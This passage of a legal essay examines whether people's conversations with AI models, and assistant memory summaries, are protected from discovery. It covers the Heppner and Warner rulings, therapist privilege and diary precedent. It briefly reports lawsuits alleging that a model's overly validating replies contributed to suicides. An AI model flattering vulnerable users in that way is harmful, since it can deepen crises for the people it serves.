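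In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) decided for the prosecutors. His simplest reason was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to defeat the privilege. Some commentators had argued that this is irrelevant because a chatbot is more like a word processor than a correspondent. He answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. That is true, but using one doesn't remove a privilege that would otherwise apply. A court can protect confidential notes that a client types for a lawyer on a laptop, so Heppner could still try to show that his reports were notes of this kind.

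The judge rejected that argument because he found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, Anthropic collected prompts and replies, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. He also cited the January order on the 20 million ChatGPT logs to support the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in what they voluntarily tell such a platform. The order only weakly supports that view, because the court that issued it gave users' privacy some weight.

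Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel", but they hadn't directed him to, so the judge asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude says it doesn't give any. When the prosecutors asked Claude about this, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This part of the opinion is the least convincing, because Claude's reply to a prosecutor is poor evidence of what Heppner had wanted earlier, and a client can prepare for a meeting with a lawyer without being told to.

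Heppner later gave the reports to his lawyers, but this did not make them privileged, because sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not change its status. In a footnote, the judge added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege, just as if he had told any other outsider. This could affect many ordinary users. If Ruth pastes her lawyer's letter into an assistant to ask what a phrase means, she might lose the privilege for the advice in the letter.

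The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither written the reports nor asked for them. The lawyers conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time, although they affected it later. In Rakoff's view, work product exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and these reports came from Heppner's own thinking.

In pretrial discovery, a rule of criminal procedure lets a defendant withhold documents he made for his own defence. The judge held that the rule did not apply to the reports, because agents had taken them under a warrant. Heppner might have kept them private if the prosecutors had needed to ask him for them.

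### When a lawyer tells the client to use the tool

Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent.

The idea comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an accountant at a tax law firm refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client. A federal appeals court compared him to an interpreter, because a lawyer may need someone to explain a client's accounts. The privilege can cover what the client tells that person in confidence, as long as the aim is to get the lawyer's advice. If the client only wants the accountant's advice, there is no privilege.

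Under the *Kovel* rule, Ruth's lawyer could ask her to have an assistant turn her messages about the leak into a dated chronology, because the lawyer needs one to advise her. A casual suggestion that she try ChatGPT probably wouldn't be enough. Even with a lawyer's instruction, the privacy policy would still be a problem, because the provider could train on the exchange and disclose it. A careful lawyer would therefore choose a service whose contract forbids both.

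It is still unclear how much such a contract would help. Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* that the *Heppner* opinion did not address whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether anyone at Anthropic would ever have read his chats. The opinion also did not address how to treat business versions with negotiated confidentiality terms.

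Lawyers' own conversations with an assistant are more likely to be protected. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in Concord Music Group's lawsuit against Anthropic. The court treated the prompts and settings from an investigation of the AI system as opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind of work product, because they reflected the lawyers' ideas about how to question the system.

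### A litigant without a lawyer

On 10 February 2026, the day Heppner lost in New York, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected another person's chats. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to answer legal questions and draft filings. The company demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) rejected the demand. He held that she could claim work-product protection and had not waived it, because AI programs "are tools, not persons" and she had not disclosed anything to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

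The order carries less weight than its fame suggests. Patti denied the request as untimely because the company filed it 18 days after discovery closed. His alternative reasons were that the material was irrelevant, or so marginal that producing it would be disproportionate, and that the work-product doctrine would protect it anyway. The company cited no case law for its waiver theory, only a legal news service article containing rhetorical questions.

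In the same order, Patti made Warner sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, so the company could seek those records but not her drafts with ChatGPT.

### How far the two rulings conflict

The rulings do not conflict on attorney-client privilege, because Patti did not decide that question. They differ on work product partly because the facts differ. Warner represented herself, so her thoughts about the case were the advocate's thoughts. Heppner had lawyers who were preparing his defence separately.

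The procedural rules also explain some of the difference. Warner's case was civil, so it fell under Rule 26(b)(3), which protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative". Heppner's was criminal, and Rakoff relied on appeals court decisions that stress protecting lawyers' thinking. Even so, McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls it surprising that Heppner lost on work product as well as privilege.

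But the judges also disagree about the law. Rakoff expressly rejected *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021). In that civil case, a magistrate judge in his own court protected a plaintiff's messages to a lawyer who later became her husband, without requiring proof that a lawyer had directed the work. If *Shih* was wrongly decided, then in civil cases too, people with lawyers would often lose protection for material they prepared themselves.

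The text and history of Rule 26(b)(3), however, support protecting material that parties prepare themselves, and this is the better reading for civil cases. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, recounts that some courts had protected only lawyers' material before the drafting committee amended the rule in 1970 to cover parties' own material.

### Where courts now lean

Dominguez Braswell was deciding a discrimination suit that Archie Morgan had brought without a lawyer. She held that the work-product doctrine could protect his use of AI. But she ordered him to name any AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential documents, so the employer could check whether he had compromised them. She also barred both sides from putting such documents into an AI service unless its provider had promised by contract not to train on or disclose them. She acknowledged that this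 restriction ruled out most free or cheap tools, and that people without lawyers might suffer most.

In June a New York state judge followed her reasoning in a case where the demand went straight to the provider. The plaintiffs in a business dispute had subpoenaed OpenAI for John Recchio's prompts and uploads and the chatbot's replies. Recchio was representing himself, and the subpoena covered material that he had used to prepare filings or that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed the subpoena without mentioning the Stored Communications Act. Litigants can therefore sometimes keep their chats from an opponent without a ruling on whether the Act covers chatbots. But this protection covers only preparation for the case, so it would not cover Ruth's late-night conversations about her panic attacks.

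The most helpful ruling for people with lawyers came from the Texas Business Court on 3 June, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. According to The Texas Lawbook, Kris Tate had used ChatGPT to work through a commercial dispute, much as Heppner had used Claude, but the Texas court read its work-product rule differently from the federal court in New York. Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party". Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately and protected most of them.

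*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the ruling the first to apply the doctrine to a represented party using AI in an ordinary commercial case. It also reports that Dorfman ordered the company to produce pages that were not work product and to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) notes that the ruling is only a minute entry, a brief note in the court's record. Other courts may give it less weight for that reason.

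A Massachusetts judge reached the opposite conclusion on 16 June, in *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*. Earl Wade Shealy had received a letter about a possible default on a promissory note. Although he had a lawyer for the transaction, he sent the papers to his romantic partner, Debbi Fields, who had ChatGPT analyse them and draft a reply. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* reports that the court accepted neither Fields nor ChatGPT as his representative.

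New England Biz Law Update (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that work product protection does not cover a partner's queries or the replies "unless performed at the direction of counsel". *Client AI use can sink work product protection* (Costello and Tierney, 2026) describes this as a holding on the facts before the court. Someone who typed the prompts personally would have a stronger claim than Shealy, though the judge's reliance on *Heppner* suggests the claim might still fail in her court.

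Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions in the roughly four months starting with *Heppner*, none reviewed by an appeals court. Most of the civil rulings favour protection, but some are cautious. In *Tym v. Cerno*, the court adopted the reasoning from Morgan's case "at this time and for this case only". Few of the rulings involve people with lawyers, so Ruth could not safely predict what a court would do if she hired a lawyer and kept asking the assistant about her case.

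Expert witnesses get much less protection, because the other side is entitled to test their methods. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge treated the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her as part of the basis for her opinions, and that nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts.

Heppner may give an appeals court its first chance to consider the question. A jury convicted him on four counts in May. Kelly (2026), in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, reports that the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date and that he reportedly plans to appeal. If his new lawyers challenge the privilege ruling, the appeals court could leave the question undecided by finding that the Claude documents did not affect the verdict.

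### Why email stays privileged

The confidentiality argument in *Heppner* is hard to reconcile with how the law treats email. When Ruth emails her lawyer, a company stores the message, scans it for spam and may have to give it to the police, but the email stays privileged. Under statutes in New York and California, a privileged message does not lose protection just because it was sent electronically and the people who carried it could have read it. Dominguez Braswell asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited confidentiality. She found the case for privacy arguably stronger with chatbots, because companies design them to draw people into candid conversation.

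A defender of Rakoff could reply that an email company carries Ruth's message to a lawyer, whereas Heppner's messages went only to Claude. That is a good reason to deny the privilege, but the reason is that Heppner wasn't writing to a lawyer, and the privacy policy adds little to it.

Training is a more serious difference, because an email company that only delivers Ruth's message does not use it to build another product. According to Baker Donelson, the court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* barred the parties from uploading discovery material to open AI tools partly because nobody could practically retrieve data once a provider had trained a model on it. Still, training does not normally let another person read the conversation. Courts would do better to ask how likely another person was to read it, and whether the user had turned training off.

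The footnote on waiver looks too harsh by that test. A letter from Ruth's lawyer is confidential legal advice, and few people would say she gave up the privilege by saving it to a cloud drive. Asking software to explain the letter is not very different. But she would be unwise to rely on this argument before more courts have accepted it.

Heppner might have had a stronger claim to privilege over his reports under English law. Its litigation privilege can cover confidential communications that a client makes mainly to obtain information or advice for a lawsuit, even if no lawyer told the client to make them. An English court would still have to decide whether the provider's terms left the exchange confidential.

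### When legal advice enters the memory summary

These 2026 rulings concerned prompts, replies and the tools people used, not memory summaries. Suppose Ruth's lawyer writes that her defence is weak because she never reported the leak in writing, and that she should settle for up to $2,500. Ruth pastes the letter into her assistant for help understanding it. The system may then add to her memory summary, alongside her children's names and her medication, that she expects to lose and can pay $2,500.

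If Ruth has not waived the privilege, her lawyer can redact those lines, because a paraphrase of privileged advice is still privileged. But the lawyer has to recognise them first, and the summary may record only that Ruth plans to settle, not that the idea came from a lawyer. Rule 26 also requires a party who withholds material as privileged to describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, which is difficult when the software has merged several conversations into one sentence.

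Work-product protection fits the summary less well than the transcript. Ruth may have typed her questions to prepare for the lawsuit, but the system summarises all her conversations and would have done so even if the landlord had never sued. Federal courts often refuse to protect documents that would have existed in much the same form without the litigation. New York's test is stricter. Fischer explains that a party there must show that the material was prepared solely for litigation. A judge could therefore protect Ruth's conversation and still order her to produce the summary of it. It would be fairer to trace each line of the summary to its source and protect the lines that reveal her preparation.

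Memory can also expose the advice to the landlord by accident. Some weeks later, Ruth asks for a polite email to him about a broken window, and the assistant's draft mentions that she could manage $2,500. If she sends it without noticing, she has disclosed this to her opponent, which even the judges who protected Warner and Morgan treat as a waiver.

The *Kovel* rule is harder to use for the same reason. Ruth's lawyer can direct one conversation, but the system may use information from it in a chat about lesson plans that no lawyer directed. Ruth would be safer using a separate account for the case, on a service her lawyer has approved, and switching memory off before she uploads the first letter. Deleting the letter later might not be enough, because details the assistant saved from it can remain after the chat is gone.

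## Should assistant memory be protected like a therapist's notes?

The rules that protect legal advice and preparation for a lawsuit do not cover what Ruth told her assistant about her panic attacks. If she had told a therapist the same things, an American court would normally have kept them from her landlord. Ordinary conversations with a chatbot have no such protection. Some of the reasons for protecting therapy also apply to assistants, but they support a narrower rule than the one for therapy.

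### The police officer and her counsellor

On 27 June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, answered a call about a fight at an apartment complex and shot and killed Ricky Allen. She said he was about to stab someone with a butcher knife. Allen's relatives testified that he was unarmed and that she had drawn her gun before leaving her car. Carrie Jaffee, the administrator of his estate, sued Redmond and the village.

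Jaffee's lawyers learned that Redmond had since attended about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. They wanted to use Beyer's notes to question Redmond. The trial judge ordered the two women to hand over the notes, and when they refused, he told the jury it could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded Allen's estate $545,000.

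An appeals court threw out the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision 7–2 in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It held that federal courts must protect confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient during diagnosis or treatment. The protection also covers the therapist's notes.

Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a doctor can often treat a physical illness with an examination and some tests, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say, and even the possibility of disclosure could make patients hold back. He wrote that the public also benefits from their treatment, such as when police officers need counselling after a shooting. He thought courts would lose little evidence, because without a privilege patients would not make the damaging admissions that their opponents in court want. All 50 states had already adopted some form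 of the privilege.

The appeals court wanted judges to set the privilege aside whenever the need for evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. Stevens rejected this because patients must be able to predict, when they speak, whether the conversation will stay private. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all." English courts take roughly the approach he rejected. They recognise no privilege for doctors or therapists, but a judge considers confidentiality when deciding whether disclosure is necessary.

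Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, writing that the privilege would cause "occasional injustice" because some people would lose a valid claim or defence for lack of evidence. He wrote that most people have always worked through their troubles with parents, friends and bartenders, and that no privilege covers a conversation with one's mother. He also asked how psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed if patients were so afraid of disclosure. Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined only the part of the dissent about social workers, whose training Scalia thought too slight and too varied to justify the privilege.

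*Jaffee* applies to federal claims. The rent dispute would fall under state law, and state privileges differ in whom they cover and what exceptions they allow.

### What counts as a psychotherapy note

Separate federal rules restrict what a clinic may do with its records. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, defines *psychotherapy notes* as a mental health professional's notes on what a patient said in counselling, kept apart from the rest of the medical record. With few exceptions, the clinic needs the patient's written authorisation to disclose them, even to another doctor. The exceptions include disclosing the notes to prevent a serious and imminent threat and using them to defend the therapist when the patient sues.

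The definition of psychotherapy notes leaves out medication, session times, test results and any summary of the patient's diagnosis, symptoms or progress. These go in the ordinary record, which gets less protection. HIPAA permits disclosure of health information under court orders and some subpoenas, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out.

So even if these rules applied to Ruth's assistant, they would fit its memory summary badly. A line recording her medication and panic attacks looks like an entry in the ordinary record, and the system stores it beside her lesson plans. The transcript of a conversation she had on a bad night is closer to what the rules protect, although no professional wrote it.

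But HIPAA applies to health plans, data clearinghouses, healthcare providers who bill electronically and the contractors who handle records for them. Moen (2026) explains in *ai therapy apps and your privacy* that it does not cover most consumer apps. HIPAA would probably apply if Ruth's clinic supplied the assistant under contract, but it does not apply merely because she talks to a consumer product about her health.

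The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fills part of the gap. Its breach notification rule, last updated in July 2024, requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. The agency has also obtained orders against BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral, three health companies that shared users' data with advertisers. The rule and these orders would not stop the landlord from asking Ruth for her chats in discovery.

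### When patients lose the privilege

Even a therapist's notes might not have stayed private once Ruth countersued over her panic attacks. Most states have a *patient-litigant exception*, under which a patient who relies on a mental condition in a claim or defence loses at least some of the privilege. It would be unfair to let Ruth claim money for the attacks while preventing the landlord from finding out what else might have caused them.

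Federal courts disagree about how easily a patient triggers the exception. In *Doe v. Oberweis Dairy* (2006), an appeals court in Chicago held that if a plaintiff seeks damages for emotional distress, the defendant can obtain records of her psychological state. In *Koch v. Cox* (2007), an appeals court in Washington protected a man's therapy records after he dropped his claim for emotional distress, even though he had acknowledged having depression. In a court that followed *Koch*, Ruth could keep a therapist's notes private by suing only over the damp.

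The exception would have limited how much a therapist-style privilege helped R.K.C. He had sued over his own mental health, so the social media companies could probably have obtained a therapist's notes too.

A second limit applies when a patient is a danger to other people. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar killed her that October. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Many other states have adopted a version of this duty.

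A therapist who has a duty to warn does not necessarily have to testify later. In a footnote to *Jaffee*, Stevens wrote that the privilege must give way if disclosure by the therapist is the only way to avert a serious threat. According to the evidence treatise chapter *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, some federal courts have read this as an exception that permits testimony, while others distinguish warning someone from testifying. The second view is more convincing because a warning can save a life, whereas the danger has usually passed by the time of a trial.

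Patients can also lose the privilege by telling an outsider what they told the therapist. Suppose Ruth types an account of each therapy session into her assistant to think it over. A court that treats the assistant's provider as an outsider, as Judge Rakoff treated Anthropic in *Heppner*, could decide that she has waived the privilege for whatever she repeated, leaving the accounts in the assistant's memory unprotected.

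### Would people stop confiding?

Stevens's argument depends on people saying less if courts can obtain what they say. In the 2025 essay *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins, an American law professor, doubts that this holds for chatbots. People already tell chatbots intimate things without any privilege, so he considers the benefit of adding one speculative.

This argument is stronger for chatbots than it was for therapy. By 1996 every state gave therapy patients some form of privilege, though not all federal courts honoured it. Chatbot users have never had one, and many may not know that a court can order disclosure. If so, a privilege would not make them more candid today, though publicity about cases like R.K.C.'s could make them less candid later.

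The point also weakens Stevens's claim that courts would lose little evidence. He assumed that without a privilege, the damaging statements would never be made, but Ruth's already exist. If a legislature protected them now, the landlord would lose evidence about when her attacks began.

Another reason for privileges is to protect people's dignity, and it holds even if a privilege changes no one's behaviour. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) describes a theory on which lawyer-client privilege does this by giving someone in legal trouble a safe place to talk to at least one person who is on their side. The theory fits an assistant awkwardly, because an assistant isn't a person and a company that trains on Ruth's messages has interests of its own.

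Reading out what somebody wrote during a panic attack can humiliate them, whether they wrote it to a person or an AI. That is a good reason to limit who sees it, but a weaker reason for an absolute privilege. Scalia acknowledged that courts could spare patients needless intrusion without excluding the most direct and conclusive evidence.

### Help from something without a licence

A privilege also has to protect something valuable enough to justify keeping evidence from a court. *AI's privacy tipping point*, a 2026 op-ed in The Hill, says forty million people ask ChatGPT health questions each day. That figure shows how many people use it this way, but not whether the answers help them.

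*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that one model's overly validating replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The company retired the model in 2026. Stevens could point to an established profession and a broad consensus that its patients need confidentiality, but neither exists yet for a general assistant that also writes lesson plans.

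The strongest argument for protecting assistant memory is unequal access to care. Stevens extended the privilege to social workers partly because their clients often included poor people who could not afford a psychiatrist. If Ruth tells an assistant about her panic attacks because she can't afford a therapist, the law doesn't protect her account as it would a richer woman's account to a therapist. Robbins accepts that this is unfair but says the remedy is better access to care. That may be right in the long run, but Ruth's chats would remain unprotected until access improves.

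Robbins's main objection is that no professional is involved. He finds four features in the established privileges: a trusting human relationship, a duty of confidentiality that binds the listener, communication for a protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. In his view, privileges protect relationships, so software doesn't qualify just because it can do part of a therapist's job. He notes that a calculator can do some of an accountant's work, but nobody suggests a calculator privilege.

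The duty of confidentiality is the most important of the four. A therapist who gossips about Ruth can lose her licence, but a company breaks no professional rule when it rewrites its privacy policy to allow more uses of Ruth's chats. A legislature could create an equivalent duty, with penalties, which would answer much of Robbins's objection. It would have to do so before or when it grants the privilege, because it is hard to justify hiding Ruth's chats from a court while the company studies them to sell advertising.

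State law can also complicate the comparison with a therapist. In 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A state with such a ban is unlikely to give software a therapist's privilege. But a privilege exists for the patient's benefit, and the law sometimes protects a patient who makes an honest mistake. The draft federal rule that Stevens relied on would have covered a patient who reasonably but wrongly believed that the listener was a doctor. Someone whose companion app claimed to be a licensed psychologist might have a better argument than Ruth, who knows she is using software.

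### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, after Judge Wang ordered the company to preserve deleted chats. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor." Barczentewicz notes in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* that OpenAI has used its fight with the New York Times to illustrate the need for such a privilege. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the idea, because a privilege for users' chats would have helped it resist the newspapers' demand. That interest is a reason to look closely at whom a privilege would protect, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

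The idea is older than ChatGPT. Ward, a lawyer writing for the firm Ifrah Law, cites a 2007 article in which Matthew Werner proposed a qualified privilege for search queries.

A New York Times op-ed, reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next as *Chatbot confessions*, proposes a more detailed version of the privilege. It would protect conversations in which a person seeks counsel or works through emotions. Users could mark a session as protected in the app, or claim the privilege later if the context supported it. The company would have to report a user who posed an immediate danger or had already caused harm, and courts could order disclosure of chats used to plan or commit a crime.

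The op-ed applies this to the case of Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom federal prosecutors charged with starting a small fire that later became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. He pleaded not guilty. According to the complaint, he had told ChatGPT how "amazing" it felt to burn a Bible, and on New Year's Day he asked it whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. The op-ed would protect the remark about the Bible but not the question about the cigarette, which it compares to an internet search.

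That line is hard to defend. A person who asks whether he is at fault is asking for legal advice, which is one of the things the proposal is meant to protect. If the proposal's own example is debatable, users could not predict which of their chats were protected. Stevens refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence because that would make protection unpredictable. The reporting duty also goes well beyond *Tarasoff*, which concerns future violence, because it covers harm a user has already caused. Companies would have to report many of the users who confess to such harm.

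Roth and Wexler would rather apply existing law. They argue that the *Kovel* rule also covers a necessary helper whom the client chooses, since the court in that case saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer supplies and one the client brings along. A similar argument could work for therapy. If Ruth used the assistant to put into words what she wanted to tell her therapist on Tuesday, she could say that it helped her receive treatment. The argument would not cover what she told the assistant on the winter nights when she had no therapist.

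Users of companion apps might prefer to compare their chats with conversations between spouses, which have their own legal privilege. Cheong argues against letting people marry an AI and gain the legal rights of marriage, including that privilege. One of her reasons is that a relationship with an AI depends on corporate policy and continued payments, which makes it a subscription. She instead favours specific protections for people in such relationships.

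### Arizona's one-sentence bill

Arizona came fairly close to creating the privilege. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged whenever the same communication with a human professional would have been. In Sievers (2026), *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*, the bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a lawyer, argues that people need to speak fully and frankly to get good medical or legal advice, and that the bill would let courts develop the details.

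The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 in February, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). A Senate committee held it in March without a vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June.

The bill left much for courts to decide. Ruth could have seen a doctor or a counsellor about her panic attacks, and a judge would have had to decide which of the two her assistant had replaced. The choice would have mattered because the Senate's fact sheet lists an exception for clear and imminent danger only for behavioural health professionals. It is also unclear whether a memory summary counts as "a person's communication", since the system writes it. And an Arizona statute could not have controlled privilege for federal claims in federal court.

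| | Therapist privilege in federal courts | The op-ed's proposal | Arizona's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations covered | Confidential ones during diagnosis or treatment | Those seeking counsel or working through emotions | Any that would be privileged with a human professional |
| Danger to others | Courts disagree about testimony | Company must disclose | Not stated |
| Patient sues over own mental state | Patient may lose the privilege; courts disagree how easily | Not stated | Not stated |
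| Limits on the company's own use of chats | Does not arise | Not stated | Not stated |

### Regulating the company instead

Robbins thinks legislatures should protect users' privacy without keeping evidence from courts. For mental health conversations, he recommends short retention periods, model training only with the user's consent, independent audits, and narrow access under a judge's supervision. Companies would have to follow these rules long before any lawsuit. In a lawsuit, a judge could read disputed chats privately, redact them, or restrict who sees them. He notes that even the EU's data protection law, which gives people strong rights over their data, creates no evidentiary privilege for AI conversations.

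Most recent bills take a similar approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and includes limits on collecting and sharing data among its categories. A 2025 Utah law already restricts the sale and sharing of what users type into mental health chatbots. The law probably does not cover a general assistant like Ruth's, and it regulates the chatbot's supplier, so a court could still order a user to produce her own copy.

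The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would impose privacy and security duties on chatbot providers. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon want to extend health data protections to information that AI services collect, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act is stricter about children. According to his office, it would ban profiling and let companies use a minor's messages only to reply or to fix safety problems. Under such a law, the company might not have had a memory summary of a teenager like R.K.C. that anyone could demand.

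Rules like these limit what records exist and who holds them, but they do little to protect what remains in Ruth's own account. The supervised access that Robbins describes would help there. Stevens would object, rightly, that people won't speak freely if their protection depends on a judge's later decision. But case-by-case review can still stop lawyers from exposing more about Ruth's winter than a case requires.

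For now, the better rule for general assistants seems to be that a judge reads conversations about mental health before the opposing party does, and releases only passages that the party substantially needs and cannot get elsewhere. A fuller privilege would make more sense for a service that is designed for support, has evidence that it helps people, and has a legal duty to keep what they say confidential.

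### What a workable privilege must settle

The user should hold the privilege, as a patient does. A provider that receives a subpoena should have to notify her and claim the privilege on her behalf, because she may not know about the demand. But the provider should not be able to waive the privilege for her, and its privacy policy should not count as her waiver.

Deciding which conversations qualify is harder. A "support mode" that the user switches on would give a clear answer, but Ruth might not think to use it during a panic attack, and a fraudster would use it to hide evidence. Robbins predicts that people would relabel ordinary conversations and pass damaging documents through an AI to hide them. Passing documents through an AI should fail, as it does with lawyers, because sharing an unprivileged document does not protect it. To limit relabeling, switching on support mode could create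 only a presumption that the chat is protected, which a judge could overturn after reading it privately.

Protected conversations, like a lawyer's advice, would also have to stay out of the general memory summary. A statute could require this separation, as HIPAA does for psychotherapy notes.

Ruth should lose the privilege for what she chooses to show other people or use as evidence. If she sues over her panic attacks, the landlord should get her conversations from the relevant months about what caused them, but not the rest of her support sessions. The privilege also shouldn't cover conversations used to plan a crime.

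An exception for danger is the hardest to design. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege may require providers to be unable, or legally forbidden, to read protected conversations. Providers then could not warn a victim about a threat made in one. Lawmakers would have to choose between allowing some monitoring, which weakens confidentiality, and relying on the software to direct the user to emergency help. If they allow monitoring, they should permit disclosure only to prevent the harm, and keep the conversation out of a later trial unless another exception applies.

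The privilege must not become a defence for the company. When a user sues because an assistant encouraged her to hurt herself, she should be able to produce her own transcripts, and the company should be able to use the relevant ones in reply, as a therapist can when a patient sues. Other users' conversations are a harder problem, because a bereaved family might need them to prove that the company knew its model often answered suicidal people badly, and the company could refuse, citing those users' privacy. EPIC, a privacy group, supports a New Jersey bill that combines privacy safeguards with a right for people harmed by chatbots to hold companies accountable in court. A privilege statute would need both. For instance, it could let a neutral expert search other users' chats and give the family the model's replies without identifying the users.

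## Is assistant memory like a diary?

Ruth's late-night messages about her panic attacks read much like diary entries. American law now gives diaries very little protection, so the comparison helps her less than she might expect. If she had described that winter in a notebook, her landlord could have asked for the relevant pages in discovery. Her memory summary is less like a diary because software wrote it. It resembles notes somebody else kept about her, so it is weaker evidence of what she thought or did.

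### How diaries lost their protection

American courts once protected private papers under the Fifth Amendment, which says that nobody shall be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". In the leading case, *Boyd v. United States* (1886), two partners had supplied glass for a government building and could import replacements without paying duty. Officials suspected them of claiming this exemption twice, and a court ordered them to produce the invoice for an earlier shipment of 29 cases of glass. The Supreme Court held that forcing people to produce their private books and papers was the same as forcing them to testify against themselves, so its reasoning also protected diaries.

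The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned most of this over the next ninety years. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), tax investigators wanted workpapers that accountants had prepared for several taxpayers, who had given them to their lawyers. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment prevents compelled self-incrimination and does not protect private information as such. Nobody had forced the accountants to write the workpapers, so their contents were not compelled testimony. The Court noted in a footnote that the case did not involve the "special problems of privacy" that a subpoena for a diary might raise.

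Justice William Brennan agreed with the result but warned that the majority's reasoning would eventually be extended to diaries. He called a person's papers "little more than an extension of his person" and saw no principle that would protect a thought in someone's head but not the same thought on paper. The majority had the better reading of the Fifth Amendment's text, which forbids compelled testimony and doesn't mention privacy. But that reading left people dependent on other laws to protect the thoughts they write down.

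*United States v. Doe* (1984) extended *Fisher* to a businessman's own records. The Court held that their contents had no protection because he had created them voluntarily, but it protected him from having to hand them over. *Dear Diary--Can You Be Used Against Me?* (Will, 1994) describes how lower courts then disagreed about more personal papers. In 1993 a federal appeals court in New York refused to protect the contents of a man's calendar.

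Senator Bob Packwood of Oregon soon tested the point with a real diary, which ran to more than 8,000 pages and went back to 1969. He mentioned it in his testimony to the Senate Ethics Committee, which was investigating allegations that he had made unwanted sexual advances to 26 women. He let the committee read some of the diary, but stopped when the committee became interested in other possible misconduct. The committee then subpoenaed the entries from 1989 onwards.

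In *Senate Select Committee on Ethics v. Packwood*, district judge Jackson (1994) ordered Packwood to comply. According to Will, the court held that the Fifth Amendment does not protect the contents of any personal papers. Packwood asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order while he appealed. Chief Justice Rehnquist refused in *Packwood v. Senate Select Committee on Ethics* (1994), partly because the justices had just declined to review the calendar case. Packwood gave up two weeks later, citing legal bills of more than $1 million. The Supreme Court had still not ruled on a diary, but its refusals gave diarists little reason to expect protection.

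Germany's Constitutional Court came closer to protecting diaries. It recognises a core of private life that the state may not enter even to solve a serious crime. In 1989 its judges split four to four on whether this core included a convicted murderer's private notes about his state of mind, so his conviction stood.

### What the Fifth Amendment still protects

Ruth can't use what remains of the Fifth Amendment protection, because it applies only to evidence that could help convict someone of a crime. Suppose instead that Tom, a shopkeeper, has filed for bankruptcy, and federal prosecutors suspect him of hiding $40,000 from his creditors. He has discussed his money with an assistant for years.

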